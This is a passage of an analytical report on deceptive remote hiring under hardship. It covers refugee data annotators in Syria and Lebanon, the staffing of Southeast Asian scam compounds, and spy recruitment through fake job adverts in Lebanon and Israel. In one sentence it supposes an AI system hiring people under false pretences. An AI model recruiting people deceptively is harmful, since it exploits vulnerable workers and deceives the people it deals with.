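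Another colleague, Hind, worked eight hours a day for a month on images for self-driving cars. The employer changed the rate at the end, and according to the essay she received less than she had spent on electricity and internet, though according to the film's summary she made a minimal profit. Alrayes writes that workers usually compare their costs with the expected pay before they accept a project, so, like the Venezuelans, they do look into an offer when their own money is at stake.

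### Power, payment and language

Places in Damascus that sell electricity and internet access charged $0.50 to $1.50 an hour, about what Alrayes and his colleagues earned an hour. In Lebanon, some of Al Hammada's team spent $10 to $30 on a stable connection for a project that paid $40 to $150. One participant in *Security Patchworking in Lebanon* (2023) said that some phone and data packages cost as much as a month's minimum wage, and people there often depended on neighbours to get online. The difficulty of getting online makes these workers less reliable, as it did the Venezuelans.

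Language and education further limit who can do this work. Alrayes says workers were trained with long videos and complicated documents in foreign languages, so they had to guess at the rules and lost pay when they guessed wrong. For *Syrian women refugees in Jordan* (2017), Hunt, Samman and Mansour-Ille held four focus groups with 36 women to find out whether online platforms could employ them. They concluded that local services such as home catering and beauty work suited the women better. Few Syrian refugees in Jordan spoke good English, the camps had almost no internet, and only about 5 per cent of the refugees had any higher education, so Al Hammada's team of ten graduates is far from typical.

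Refugees in Lebanon also had trouble getting paid because they could not open bank accounts. One annotator joined the platform Appen and did transcription worth $2 a clip, but Appen refused to pay him because he had given a friend's payment account in Iraq and the names did not match. The friend, acting as a human proxy, then opened an Appen account in his own name, did the tasks again, and sent the money on by Western Union. Both men wanted only to collect honest wages, but such arrangements teach refugees without bank accounts, and the friends who help them, how to work under another person's name.

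Humans in the Loop avoids the problem by paying a local organisation, which sends the money to annotators by transfer. Al Hammada's team did not need a valid residence permit to collect it, though it could take two months to arrive. In late 2024 the company first asked annotators directly how much had reached them, and found that some could be losing up to 40 per cent to fees, currency conversion and other deductions. In March 2025 it limited partners' deductions to 10 per cent.

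Al Hammada's inquiry and Alrayes's film predate the fall of the Assad government in December 2024 and the later easing of sanctions, so some of these obstacles may since have shrunk. Sanctions still prevented Alyanak and colleagues from paying some participants in their audit, which ended in May 2025. Wages have been slower to change. In October 2025, nearly a year into the new government, Damage's *The Silent War of Syria's Construction Workers* (2025) described miserable pay. Workers' share of national income had fallen from 30 per cent in 2010 to 9 per cent in 2023, and low pay still gave Syrians with a laptop good reason to look for an employer abroad.

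### "I hope this isn't for weapons"

Fatma was dividing satellite images into trees, bushes, cars, people, roads and buildings when Miceli met her. Miceli asked whether the pictures might show Syria. Fatma thought the architecture and vehicles looked familiar. Then she whispered that she hoped the work wasn't for weapons.

Fatma had no way to find out, because the images did not carry the client's name. Miceli, a researcher with access to the manager, could not be certain either. The manager said that the client was a central European company developing autopilots for aircraft. This matched the company's website, according to which the technology was also used in drones, including for surveillance. So even knowing the client would not have answered her question, because the same labels can help a passenger plane or a surveillance drone recognise the ground.

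Miceli was later more definite, saying in *How We Made Data Workers' Inquiry* that the Syrians in Bulgaria were labelling images "for drones and swarm technologies". Her 2024 article mentions drones as one possible use of this client's product, but does not link the client to swarms or weapons.

Fatma's colleague Ali, who ran projects for the firm, was in a different position. He was supervising the labelling of damaged cars for a Spanish client, and when the researchers asked why the client wanted the pictures, he replied, "I am not sure, because I don't ask about this." He could have learned something by asking, since the founder believed the images were for an app to process insurance claims, so opacity does not explain his failure to check. But photographs of dented doors give little cause for alarm, and Ali felt that the instructions contained everything he needed, so his case is a weak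 test of whether need makes people less curious.

An intern at the firm saw a lack of curiosity among the refugees. She had never heard any of them ask about the ethics of a project that sorted faces by sex, age and ethnicity, and she attributed this partly to the difficulty of explaining such matters across languages. She also thought that clients would "prefer an outsourcing company that doesn't ask too many questions". The founder did not know where the face photographs came from, or whether the people in them had agreed to their use. If the firm did not ask its clients, annotators would not have found out by asking their manager.

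In 2021 Miceli ran a three-day workshop with 15 data workers inside Syria. They worried about the privacy of people in the data and wanted a mandatory clause requiring clients to disclose how they would use it. Miceli had designed the workshop partly to draw out such concerns, and 15 people cannot represent a whole workforce. The workshop does show that these workers, who needed the income in a collapsed economy, still cared what their work was for, but not how many of them would have given up a project because of how the client planned to use the data.

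Fatma and the workshop participants had this concern but lacked the power to check, so their continued work for unknown clients is weak evidence of how much they would tolerate.

### Letting the employer do the checking

A humanitarian employer can ask clients questions that its workers cannot. Humans in the Loop's *Ethical AI* rules out military and defence clients, any technology meant to injure people, content moderation, and uses that the EU's AI Act classes as an unacceptable risk. The company adopted the policy in 2021, according to its *Impact Report 2021*. The manager in Sofia had already turned down projects to train AI for weapons, telling a client that the firm worked with people affected by conflict. Fatma could not have done that, because she never spoke to clients. If she had quietly declined a weapons project, a colleague could have taken it, whereas the manager's refusal meant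 that nobody at the firm would work on it.

The protection depends on what clients say about themselves. The autopilot company passed, although its product had a second use that might have troubled Fatma. Alyanak and colleagues list smart-city surveillance and facial recognition among the applications that have used Humans in the Loop's data, and people who fled a police state may object to those as strongly as to weapons. A buyer hiding its purpose behind a plausible start-up would have to deceive only one manager, and the annotators would then have little reason to be suspicious.

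Disclosure to the workers themselves would be a second safeguard. The company promises to explain each project's purpose in the guidelines, and Humans in the Loop's *Fair work* promises to do so in a written agreement. But Alyanak and colleagues found that in 2024 some subcontracted workers had not received the form setting out a project's terms. The company now collects signed copies. As the audit describes it, the form covers pay, duration, targets and a contact address, but not the project's purpose. The Fairwork standard requires a contract to name the worker's direct employer but not the client, so a company could earn full marks even if its annotators didn't know who the client was.

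Humans in the Loop scored 6 out of 10. It earned both points for pay and both for management, but none for worker representation. The auditors received 19 survey replies and held six interviews, at a company with about 125 active annotators a quarter. They recruited participants through invitations passed on by the company and its partners. The company made 14 changes during the audit, including providing direct contact addresses for subcontracted workers, some of whom previously had no way to reach it.

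Workers mostly complain about dependence, which screening clients does not reduce. The company gives priority to countries where other remote jobs are unavailable, according to S4YE's *Humans in the Loop*. This is a sensible way to choose whom to help, but it also means the workers would find it hard to leave. One of Al Hammada's colleagues wondered whether the firm chose refugees to support them or because they could not demand their rights.

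This dependence matters most to annotators who object to a project. When the audit began, an annotator who volunteered for work and then withdrew received a strike, and three strikes meant no offers for six months. Since April 2025 the company has waived strikes for people who can document illness, pregnancy, caring duties or other extenuating circumstances. Humans in the Loop also states on its *About us* page that workers have the right to withdraw. But the listed exceptions do not include moral objections, so an annotator in Fatma's position who withdrew halfway through might still receive a strike.

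## Scam compounds staffed through false job offers

Humans in the Loop questions its clients because its annotators cannot do so themselves. Recruiters for scam compounds also act as intermediaries between jobseekers and an employer they have never met, but they lie about who that employer is. A scam compound is a guarded site where criminal groups house workers and make them defraud strangers online, often by befriending targets and steering them towards fake investment sites. Unlike data annotators, these workers travel to the job, and many learn what the work is only after a manager has taken their passports.

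### Where the compounds came from

About three quarters of scam compounds are in the Mekong region, mainly in Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar, according to Interpol findings cited in the UN Human Rights Office's *A Wicked Problem* (2026). Others operate in the Gulf, West Africa and the Americas. The Myanmar Witness project, which has tracked compounds since Myanmar's 2021 coup, has identified more than 137 suspected sites there and in the wider region. AP's *Inside a huge compound on Thailand-Cambodia border where 10,000 workers scammed people* (2026) describes one at O'Smach in Cambodia that covered 197 acres. The largest compounds have their own supermarkets, restaurants and hair salons.

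A developer may build an entire compound and lease space in it to scam companies, often under the protection of local elites (Fortune, 2025). Smaller gangs use a floor of an office block or a rented house.

Many compounds began as casinos and online gambling businesses that served Chinese customers. When China closed its borders during the pandemic, those in Myanmar ran short of both Chinese gamblers and Chinese staff. They took up investment scams and advertised for workers, first in the region and then worldwide, according to the United States Institute of Peace's *Transnational Crime in Southeast Asia* (2024). GI-TOC's *Compound crime* (2025) also dates the industry's rapid growth to the pandemic. The gangs began hiring foreigners because they had lost their usual workers, though the pandemic had also put many foreigners out of work.

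### From the offer to the locked gate

Recruiters offer ordinary jobs in restaurants, sales, translation, programming or driving. They reach people through acquaintances or posts in employment groups on social media, then move the conversation to private messages. Some run several rounds of interviews and typing tests. Experts told OHCHR that gangs have learned to match the promised salary to the job, because absurdly high offers put people off.

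Recruiters hurry interested applicants, who may have only days to leave and often travel on a tourist visa because it is cheaper and quicker. One Bangladeshi engineer was working in a textile factory when a recruiter offered him a computer operator's job at more than five times his salary and pressed him to resign. His family mortgaged their farm and pond and took out a bank loan to pay a $3,000 fee, and by then he felt he had to go.

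Several survivors said that immigration officials had picked them out of the queue or that somebody had met them before passport control. At the compound, managers took their passports and often their phones, and only then produced a contract. One contract required a Bangladeshi worker to stay 18 months and earn $200,000 for the company. Managers charged workers for their recruitment and living costs and fined them for missing targets, so their debts grew. Managers beat and tortured people. Some workers had to pay to leave. One paid more than $3,000 and another was told to pay $30,000. Most of the survivors OHCHR interviewed received some wages, but none received everything the recruiter had promised.

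The compounds' walls and guards suggest that many workers would leave if they could. A remote employer who has only deceived someone cannot confine them. A freelancer who discovers that her client is a criminal can quit, although she may lose her unpaid wages. An AI system that hired people under false pretences would be equally unable to keep them from leaving, unless it also had people on site to threaten them.

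### What nineteen survivors knew

OHCHR interviewed 19 survivors remotely between July and September 2025. It recorded 12 as men, four as women and three as LGBTIQ+. They came from Myanmar, Thailand, Viet Nam, India, Bangladesh, Sri Lanka, China, Syria, Zimbabwe and South Africa. Seventeen of the 19 had entered a compound in 2023 or later. The office also drew on written statements from 15 other survivors, published testimony from 30 more, and 14 interviews with police, academics, charities and other informants. All its percentages come from a survey of the 19 interviewed survivors, so each person accounts for about five percentage points.

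| Survivors' answers | Share | People out of 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Had not known that scam compounds existed | 79% | 15 |
| Found the job through someone they trusted | 74% | 14 |
| Were actively looking for something better | 74% | 14 |
| Called the promised pay very or most important | 68% | 13 |
| Had a degree | 58% | 11 |
| Were unemployed or worked part-time | 47% | 9 |

Of the 14 who relied on someone they trusted, half were recruited by that person and the other half first heard of the job from them. Only five found the job by searching social media with no such person involved. In a separate study of 62 survivors that OHCHR cites, 79 per cent had found the job through acquaintances, so the pattern probably holds beyond this small group.

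Some of the people whom recruits trusted had fallen for the same lie, but others had not. One man's roommate in Dubai recruited him, and one woman's sister recruited her. Compound managers offered survivors between $300 and $2,000 for each new person they recruited, and told one that he could leave only if he found two replacements.

Many recruits checked their offers the way ordinary migrants do. A Thai woman asked a friend with a genuine job in Cambodia, who said the hiring process sounded like her own. An Indian man had a video call with a friend of five years, who showed him the office where he supposedly worked. A man from Myanmar met his recruiter's mother, who assured him that her daughter was well paid and happy. These were reasonable checks, but the first could not distinguish a real job from a good imitation, and the other two relied on people who were lying.

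Amy Pope, head of the UN's International Organization for Migration (IOM), said in UNOG Newsroom's *Human trafficking in online scams* that jobseekers were "not asking the follow-on questions", such as whether the employer would help them get a proper visa. The question is worth asking, but some recruiters answered it by promising to convert the tourist visa into a work permit later. A jobseeker would be safer if she refused to travel until she had the permit.

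A worker who refuses a job offer because of its warning signs may lose a genuine job, because many real jobs for migrants in Asia come with the same signs. A trade union study cited by OHCHR found that 78 per cent of Bangladeshi migrants had first heard of their job from an informal sub-agent. Another survey, of 1,200 migrants working in Thailand, found that just over a fifth had come through an unregistered broker. To someone used to this system, an unofficial recruiter in a hurry does not look especially suspicious. The survivors' failure to detect the fraud is therefore due in good part to the difficulty of telling real offers from fake ones, and is weak evidence that hardship stopped them from checking.

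*The rise of exploitation in scam centres in Southeast Asia* (Jesperson, Alffram and colleagues, 2023) reported that recruiters sought skilled and educated people. ICAT's *Forced into Crime* (2026), a joint statement by UN and other agencies, still describes victims as often educated, multilingual and good with computers. OHCHR found a wider mix, with five of its 19 survivors having no education beyond secondary school. One expert had met many survivors who could not use a phone.

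### How anyone counts the workers

IOM said in July 2026 that victims had come from more than 80 countries, according to UN News' *Forced online scams* (2026). IOM had itself helped more than 3,500 people from 39 countries between 2022 and 2025, so the higher count must come partly from other organisations' records. Tech Policy Press reports that one charity, Global Alms, has recorded victims from 78 nations.

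Estimates of the whole workforce are much less certain. The Straits Times' *UN says human trafficking into Asian scam centres is surging* (2026) reports up to 300,000 workers in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos. OHCHR puts the scam workforce at 300,000 or more, and its sources include USIP's 2024 calculation of the worldwide total.

| Place | Workers in 2023 | Basis for the number |
|---|---|---|
| Myanmar | 120,000 | UN estimate from August 2023 |
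| Cambodia | 100,000 | UN estimate from August 2023 |
| Laos | 85,000 | Mostly the population of one economic zone |
| China | 30,000 | None given |
| Dubai | 20,000 | Five sites with 3,000 to 7,000 workers each |
| Philippines | 15,000 | Assumption that many gangs had moved away |
| Other countries | 130,000 | What was left of a total of 500,000 |

The first three rows add up to 305,000. For Laos, USIP started from the 74,000 Chinese and Myanmar nationals living in the Golden Triangle economic zone and judged that most of them worked in scams or casinos. It then allowed for other nationalities and other parts of the country. USIP calculated the worldwide total separately. Chinese sources had estimated that more than a million people worked in Southeast Asia's online gambling industry before the pandemic, and USIP assumed that at least half of them had switched to scams.

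Estimates for Cambodia show how easily a count of workers can be mistaken for a count of victims. *UN Report Details Massive Scale of Southeast Asia's 'Scamdemic'* (The Diplomat, 2023) reported that the UN's drugs and crime office had cited estimates of at least 100,000 trafficking victims there, with the caution "if accurate". USIP's table gives 100,000 as the number of scammers of every kind. In July 2026, *UN says online scam center trafficking is skyrocketing* (Shelton, 2026) reported that all 300,000 were being exploited and abused. Cambodia had closed many compounds by then. A total of several hundred thousand workers in 2023 is plausible, but nobody knows how many there are now or what share of them are captives.

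### Recruits from collapsed and growing economies

Several survivors came from countries in crisis. A Sri Lankan with a degree in human resources had worked as a travel agent until the pandemic, and was living on odd jobs in construction when the recruiter found him. Sri Lanka defaulted on its foreign debt in 2022, which made it harder for people like him to recover. A Zimbabwean accepted a six-month contract because the recruiter said he could leave if he disliked the job. A man from Myanmar had lost his job in the pandemic and gone home to help his parents, whose tourism business was deep in debt.

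The survivors from India, Thailand and Viet Nam, whose economies had not collapsed, tell similar stories. The Indian man needed money to support his disabled father. A Thai woman had only a vocational certificate and thought she would find suitable work only abroad. In Viet Nam, charities report the most victims from provinces with high poverty and many informal workers. People can therefore be desperate in a growing economy, and recruiters find them easily. Scroll.in's *‘Wicked problem’* reports that nearly 7,000 Indians were rescued from compounds in Cambodia, Myanmar and Laos between 2022 and 2025, according to the Indian government.

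IOM's caseload gives some support to the idea that economic collapse matters. Most of the people it helped came from Indonesia, India, Sri Lanka, Ethiopia, Kenya and Bangladesh. Sri Lanka has only about 22 million people, compared with about 280 million in Indonesia and 1.4 billion in India, so IOM must have helped far more Sri Lankans than Indians per head of population. Ethiopia has been through a civil war and a debt default. But Indonesia, India and Kenya suffered no comparable collapse, and the caseload reflects who asked IOM for help as well as who fell victim.

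Language explains where the workers come from at least as well as economic collapse does. USIP found that compounds make workers defraud people in their own countries or in languages they speak well, so a gang that targets Chinese savers needs Chinese speakers, however well China's economy is doing. Gangs that target Americans need people who write good English, which would explain why recruiters seek out Indians, Kenyans, South Africans and Sri Lankans. Language would also explain why Venezuelans, whose economic collapse was one of the deepest in the world, are missing both from OHCHR's interviews and from IOM's largest groups, though the cost of flying them to Asia may be another reason.

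Myanmar is the strongest case for a link between economic collapse and recruitment into scam compounds. Fortune (2025) reports that scammers used to be mostly Chinese and Thai, but that young people from Myanmar and Cambodia have joined them as political instability and Myanmar's civil war have eroded their job prospects. GI-TOC, as cited by OHCHR, found recruiters targeting people fleeing conflict and destitution in Myanmar. USIP says that villagers in Karen State have few alternatives to working for a compound operator. However, the same conflict allowed compounds to spread near these villages, so it is hard to separate the effect of having few alternatives from that of living nearby. Poor residents of Cambodia's Oddar Meanchey province also had few better options than the compound in O'Smach, even though Cambodia had no civil war or currency crash.

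OHCHR cites evidence that criminals use AI models to search social media for people who seem to have money problems or difficulties at work. A hidden employer with such a tool could find an indebted graduate as easily in a rich country as in a poor one, so it would have less reason to recruit in collapsed economies.

The effect of a home country's collapse may be clearest after a worker leaves the compound. When a raid emptied part of KK Park, a large compound in Myanmar, India sent air force planes to bring its citizens home, according to Fortune. But survivors who feared persecution at home found few ways to get asylum or resettlement. OHCHR interviewed a Syrian survivor and was told that recruiters had also deceived members of Syrian religious minorities. Survivors who can't go home and have no legal right to stay where they are can easily be recruited again.

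### People who went willingly

Some workers knew that the job was fraud. The Conversation distinguishes committed criminals and trafficked captives from desperate people who join to survive and then cannot leave. The share of each group is disputed. In BusinessWorld's *Inside Southeast Asia’s scam compounds* (2026), a trafficked worker called Akshit estimated that 40 per cent of the people in his compound were there willingly and earned about $5,000 a month. This is one man's impression of one compound, but if it is right, many of the willing workers came for pay that would also tempt people in prosperous countries.

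Official and charity counts of victims differ widely. Laos removed 6,364 people from the Golden Triangle zone between September 2022 and December 2024 and formally recognised 25 of them, or 0.4 per cent, as trafficking victims. NPR's *Freed from Cambodia's scam compounds, trafficking victims face a new crisis* reports that Amnesty International interviewed 73 people who had recently left Cambodian compounds and concluded that all of them were victims. Neither figure represents the whole workforce, because Laos screened people poorly and Amnesty's interviewees may have been especially likely to want help. The Diplomat (2024) warns that many people who publicly play down the abuse have perverse incentives to do so.

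The dispute is partly about definitions. Under international law, a person's consent does not count if the recruiter used force, fraud or abuse of their vulnerability, so a worker who agreed to the job can still be a victim. Charities told OHCHR that people who had known about the scams in advance suffered the same abuse as those who had not.

People who knowingly accepted scam work often did not expect to be held prisoner. One man from Myanmar was unemployed and in hiding after joining the civil disobedience movement against the military government. He learned that a job in Shwe Kokko, a scam hub on the Thai border, involved scamming, but took it because, he said, he had no other option. Other survivors told OHCHR of colleagues who had gone on purpose because they badly needed the money. Someone in that position might also accept a harmful task from a hidden employer online, even if the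 employer described it truthfully.

### After Cambodia's crackdown

Cambodia began a large crackdown in late 2025 under foreign pressure. In October the United States sanctioned Prince Holding Group, a Cambodian conglomerate, and indicted its chairman, Chen Zhi, for allegedly directing forced-labour compounds. Cambodia sent him to China in January 2026. His lawyers deny wrongdoing. NPR reports that police raids and the fall of several alleged bosses then drove scam companies out of the country, leaving tens of thousands of foreign workers on the street without money.

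Cambodia fined the workers $10 for each day they overstayed their visas, or about $1,800 for six months. One Ugandan whom NPR interviewed had come for a delivery driver's job that a recruiter falsely promised would pay $850 a month, less than half that fine. Embassies could ask for a waiver, but the process was slow. The only shelter open to trafficking victims had a waiting list of hundreds. Charities said the police had begun to detain more people for visa offences.

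The interior ministry replied that it had rescued hundreds of thousands of scam workers and sent them home with the utmost care. That is at least twice USIP's earlier estimate of the total number of scam workers in Cambodia. The estimate may have been far too low, workers may have come and gone quickly, or the ministry may have exaggerated.

Freed workers are useful to the gangs that remain because they know the work, they are already in the region, and many have debts and no passport. BusinessWorld's informant said that most of the Prince Group compounds had stopped operating without a raid, and that some were reportedly filling up again. Mark Taylor, a consultant who used to run an anti-trafficking programme in Cambodia, told NPR that the government had dealt with only half of the problem and was ignoring the vulnerable migrants who had fuelled it.

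Survivors told OHCHR they had heard of former colleagues who returned to compounds because they were still struggling for money at home. One Bangladeshi said a Ugandan he had worked with was now homeless and unemployed, and was thinking of returning because he would at least get food and earn something. In the survey, 70 per cent of survivors wanted to migrate again for work, though not necessarily to a compound.

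These accounts are second-hand, and nobody has counted how many people return, but they are the best evidence that knowing the risks does not always protect a person with no other income. The Ugandan was considering going back even though he knew about the work, the captivity and the violence. His ignorance had been the recruiter's main advantage the first time, but his poverty might have been enough to bring him back.

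### Do warnings work?

Governments and agencies have mostly responded to false job offers with warnings. Viet Nam ran a nationwide campaign in 2024 on how to recognise online scams. In 2025 the Philippine government signed an agreement with TikTok to remove scam recruiters' accounts and promote verified jobs. China has asked some passport applicants to sign a document about the risk of trafficking in Myanmar, Cambodia and Thailand. One survivor had signed it without reading it and had not thought it applied to her.

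A Vietnamese survivor had heard rumours of compounds but discounted them because he believed the compounds existed only abroad and his job was supposed to be in Viet Nam. An expert told OHCHR that people who know the risks tell themselves they can try the job and come back if it goes badly.

OHCHR concludes that information campaigns alone are unlikely to change much, because economic pressure and habits of thought override awareness. Its survey does not really support so strong a claim, since 15 of the 19 survivors had no awareness to override, and it left out everyone who had heard of compounds and turned the job down. OHCHR also did not measure how many jobseekers in general had heard of compounds. If half of the people who received such offers had, but only four of the 19 survivors had, then people who knew were about a quarter as likely to go as people who did not. If only a fifth had,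 four out of 19 is about what one would expect if knowing gave no protection.

Neither OHCHR nor IOM reports a measured effect for any campaign. Better evidence comes from experiments that gave information to some jobseekers but not others, though these did not involve scam compounds.

OHCHR's more specific advice seems sound. It wants survivors and local health workers to give concrete warnings through channels people already trust, early enough to leave time for reflection. This fits the finding that most recruits relied on someone they knew, since posters can't easily counter a friend's recommendation. OHCHR also warns against blanket travel bans. After some countries restricted tourist visas, trafficking shifted to more dangerous routes.

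## Lebanese recruited as spies through job adverts

Lebanese security officials believe that Israel found many recruits in Lebanon after 2019 by advertising jobs at fake companies. Scam gangs have to move their workers to a compound, but an intelligence service usually wants its recruits to stay at home, because they are useful for what they can see there.

Lebanon has officially been at war with Israel for decades, and a 1955 law bans its citizens from any contact with Israelis. In 2019 its currency began to crash and its banks froze deposits, and about 80 per cent of the population ended up in poverty. In December 2022 two security sources told the news agency AFP that Lebanon had arrested 185 people since the collapse on suspicion of collaborating with Israel, compared with four or five a year before it. Prosecutors had pursued 165 of the suspects and courts had convicted 25, according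 to AFP's report in L'Orient Today, *Arrests of Israel spy suspects in Lebanon surge amid crisis*. Only three of the 185 had allegedly worked for Israel before 2019. One source said the surge happened "because of the crisis".

### From the advert to the assignment

LBCI's *Israel has recruited hundreds of spies, making use of Lebanon's collapse* (2022) reports that the recruiters opened social media accounts for fake companies, collected applications from people who wanted to earn hard currency, and then telephoned the applicants.

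Some of the assignments resembled market research. In January 2022 the Internal Security Forces, Lebanon's national police, broke up what the government called 17 spy networks. Suspects had gathered data on the economy and on the property market in Dahieh, the Beirut suburb where the armed group Hezbollah has offices, according to The Arab American News, which cites the Lebanese daily Al-Akhbar. They received $100 to $200, sent through countries in South America and described as help from relatives. Lebanon has a large diaspora there, so the transfers would not have looked odd to a bank, but recruits who thought they were earning wages had reason to question the description.

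Other tasks were harder to mistake for ordinary work. A judicial source quoted in L'Orient Today's *Lebanon arrests 21 in Israeli 'spy networks' busts* said that the suspects' main job had been to collect data on Hezbollah's military and security sites, and that handlers had exploited the suspects' difficult living conditions.

### Who knew

Some applicants did not know that an Israeli agency had contacted them. AFP's sources did not say whether these applicants had tried to find out, so they may have been careless or had no way of knowing. Anyone who looked up the company would probably have found only the page the recruiter had built.

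Several other suspects had roughly worked out who their employer was but carried on. According to one source, they had no problem with Israel and hated Hezbollah, the Iran-backed group that fought a war with Israel in 2006. Two more reportedly asked for work through the website of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, rather than answering an advert.

The January 2022 sweep is the only one with a count of how many detainees knew they were working for Israel. Al-Akhbar, which supports Hezbollah, claimed that at least 12 knew, while the rest believed they were supplying global companies or non-profit organisations. AFP counted 21 arrests, of which 12 is 57 per cent. But The New Arab's *Lebanon dismantles 'largest' Israeli spy network operating in the country* (2022) reports that police questioned at least 35 people, and 12 is about a third of 35.

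Political feeling, like hunger, can reduce the lowest pay a person will accept. Someone who hates Hezbollah may photograph its offices for very little, while a supporter might refuse any sum. But many Lebanese hated Hezbollah long before 2019, so hatred alone can't explain a sudden rise in arrests. Either the collapse gave people with a grudge a reason to act on it, or the adverts gave them an easy way to do so, or the police began to look harder.

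Detainees have a reason to plead ignorance or desperation. But a detainee gains nothing by admitting that he guessed the truth and continued because he hated Hezbollah, so that motive is probably real. The public knows of it only through an anonymous official's summary, however.

### What the arrests measure

Comparing the later surge only with the four or five arrests a year in quiet years exaggerates it. The 185 arrests after 2019 come to about 60 a year, some 13 times the rate in quiet years but only about three times the rate in the previous wave. In that wave, between April 2009 and 2014, Lebanon detained more than 100 people on suspicion of spying for Israel, or about 20 a year. Lebanon had no economic collapse at the time.

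Most of the people detained in the earlier wave were soldiers or telecoms employees, whose access to secrets would make them useful to a spy agency. The later recruits had answered job adverts. The economic collapse may have made such people available, but at about the same time, cheap advertising on social media also made it possible to hire strangers in bulk.

The number of arrests also depends on police activity. In January 2022 a single operation, begun four weeks earlier, produced more than a tenth of the three-year total. The offence under the 1955 law, which carries three to ten years of hard labour, is also broad. LBCI's source said some cases never went beyond communication, so the total of 185 includes people who may have done no spying.

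The Jewish Press (2022) says that "many observers" believe Beirut uses the suspects as scapegoats for the country's financial problems, but it names none of them. The officials who spoke to AFP instead blamed the crisis for the spying. They also had an interest in that explanation, because it reflects better on the security services than the idea that Israel had found many willing helpers.

### Warnings and trials since 2024

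In 2024, people all over Lebanon received WhatsApp messages offering remote work at $30 to $1,600 a day. General Security, a Lebanese security agency, told them to block the numbers. In L'Orient Today's *Fake job offers on WhatsApp*, one man says he blocked the number as soon as he saw an Israeli country code. One woman deleted the message without finishing it, for fear of being linked to spies, and another replied but went no further. So at least some people in a collapsed economy turned down a generous offer because of who might be behind it. Israel may not have been behind the messages. A cybersecurity expert told the newspaper that anyone can obtain a number with a foreign code, and doubted that Israeli intelligence would recruit so crudely.

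In June 2024, a Facebook page called "The Mossad" aimed adverts at people in Lebanon, inviting them to change their lives by sending a private message. The head of SMEX, a Lebanese digital rights group, told L'Orient Today that the page belonged "somehow" to Israeli intelligence.

An advert that presents itself as Israeli may come from somebody else. *I Spy With My Little Eye* (Rozmann, Koksal and Bock, 2024) describes a network of more than 35 fake recruitment websites decorated with Israeli flags and landmarks. Earlier versions were in Arabic and sought military and intelligence personnel from Syria and Hezbollah. Some people had suspected Mossad, but the researchers, who work for the security company Mandiant, concluded with high confidence that the sites served Iran, which wanted to identify those among its own and its allies' people who would work for Israel. In March 2025 Google, which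 owns Mandiant, said it was reviewing the conclusion because of new evidence. If specialists with access to the sites' technical records can't settle who built them, a jobseeker is unlikely to be able to tell.

In June 2026, Lebanon's State Security agency published a video warning of a hacking and recruitment campaign on WhatsApp and social media, as Ishac reported in *بالفيديو-أمن الدولة يحذّر من حملة اختراق وتجنيد تستهدف اللبنانيين عبر واتساب* (2026).

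Recent trials concern more serious acts, because Israel and Hezbollah have since fought another war. By October 2025 Lebanon had arrested at least 32 people for giving Israel information that helped it strike Hezbollah, according to Naharnet's *Lebanon arrests 32 people suspected of spying for Israel*. The military court had tried nine of them. It sentenced one to seven years of hard labour and another to eight for supplying names, addresses and coordinates while knowing that Israel would bomb those places. The officials quoted did not say whether the two had acted for money, politics or both.

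Two of the accused were close to Hezbollah, so hatred of the group is unlikely to explain every case. One, a religious singer whose brother had died in an Israeli strike, allegedly worked for Mossad for money. The other, whom police arrested in July 2026, allegedly gave information that led to the killing of four senior security leaders. According to Naharnet's *Lebanon detains man close to Hezbollah for allegedly spying for Israel* (2026), he travelled to Turkey to meet his handlers. An agent with that kind of access is worth meeting in person, and a phoney company's job advert would be an unlikely way to find him.

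Low-level assignments also continued. In July 2026, Saida Online's *متّهم بالعمالة لإسرائيل صوّر مستشفيات* (2026) reported that prosecutors had charged a man with filming the entrances of two Beirut hospitals. His handlers had allegedly told him to focus on patients entering and leaving the dialysis unit, presumably because they were looking for a particular person. He was doing a physical task on their behalf, and he could see that it was a strange thing to be paid for.

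A case from December 2026 shows how hard it is to establish what a recruit knew. Naharnet's *Lebanese security agencies arrest man suspected of spying for Israel* (2026) reports that a man from the southern town of Yohmor said he was looking for work online and cut contact as soon as he realised he was talking to Unit 504, the part of Israeli military intelligence that runs agents abroad. Investigators say that he communicated with the unit several times to carry out missions, and that they found specialised communication devices in his flat. If his account is true, he is in custody even though he did what a careful worker should do. A law that punishes contact itself gives people in his position a reason to keep quiet about what they have discovered.

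Courts also punish some speech as collaboration. In June 2026 a military court sentenced two activists abroad to 15 years each in absentia, one for spreading claims that Hezbollah stored weapons in the historic citadel at Baalbek, according to Naharnet's *Lebanon sentences activists in absentia for inciting Israeli attacks* (2026). Future counts of "collaborators" may therefore include political opponents as well as paid recruits.

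### Israelis who worked for Iran

Iran has recruited Israelis by similar means, although Israel's economy has not collapsed. שלו (2026), in *שמעתם עליהם כשנעצרו בחשד לריגול בשירות איראן. מה קרה להם מאז*, counts nearly 100 arrests in two years and concludes from the indictments that most of the suspects wanted quick money. The suspects include a 72-year-old man and a 13-year-old boy whom a handler had asked to photograph an air-defence battery. Courts had tried only eight people by October 2026, mostly for contact with a foreign agent rather than espionage.

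New Lines Magazine's *Dozens of Israelis Were Recruited via Telegram to Spy for Iran* (2026) summarises an investigation by the newspaper Haaretz into at least 70 of the suspects. Nearly all were from poor or marginalised backgrounds, and most were young. Handlers found them on social media, especially Telegram, and seldom paid more than a few hundred dollars. Haaretz called most of them "clueless". They thought they had found ordinary work and did not understand the danger even when a handler asked for a photograph of a packet of cigarettes or a video of a hotel lobby.

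Others think the recruits knew more. In *How Iran managed to recruit socially outcast Jews to spy on Israel* (2024), a Reuters story carried by TRT World, a former senior official of the Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service, said a surprising number of Jewish citizens had knowingly agreed to work for Iran. Both views may be right about different stages of the same job, because handlers begin with harmless errands. A 24-year-old man with gambling debts started by photographing the area around his home. According to The Jerusalem Post, police say he knew his paymasters were Iranian by the time he set out to install a camera near the defence minister's house. An 18-year-old recruit took about $1,800 to report on the hospital ward where a former prime minister was staying, even after receiving a message thanking him for contacting Iranian intelligence.

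An indictment of December 2026 describes in more detail how recruits came to realise whom they were working for. The Jerusalem Post's *Six Israelis, including IDF soldier, arrested on suspicion of spying for Iran* reports that an acquaintance in Ukraine offered a student work, supposedly watching suspected thieves and unfaithful spouses. He and his girlfriend, also a student, filmed the home of a security researcher, for which he received $400. Later, prosecutors allege, one member of the group told two others that a request to photograph an airport was clearly Iranian espionage, and one of them replied that they should demand more money. The couple refused to photograph a balloon at a military base. All of this is the prosecution's account and remains unproven.

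The Israeli cases show that a hidden employer can find recruits without a collapsed economy. According to the Shin Bet, espionage cases rose by 400 per cent in 2024, when Israel's economy was intact and Iran had increased its recruiting because of the war. If more recruiting can multiply cases by five in Israel, it could also account for much of the rise in Lebanon.

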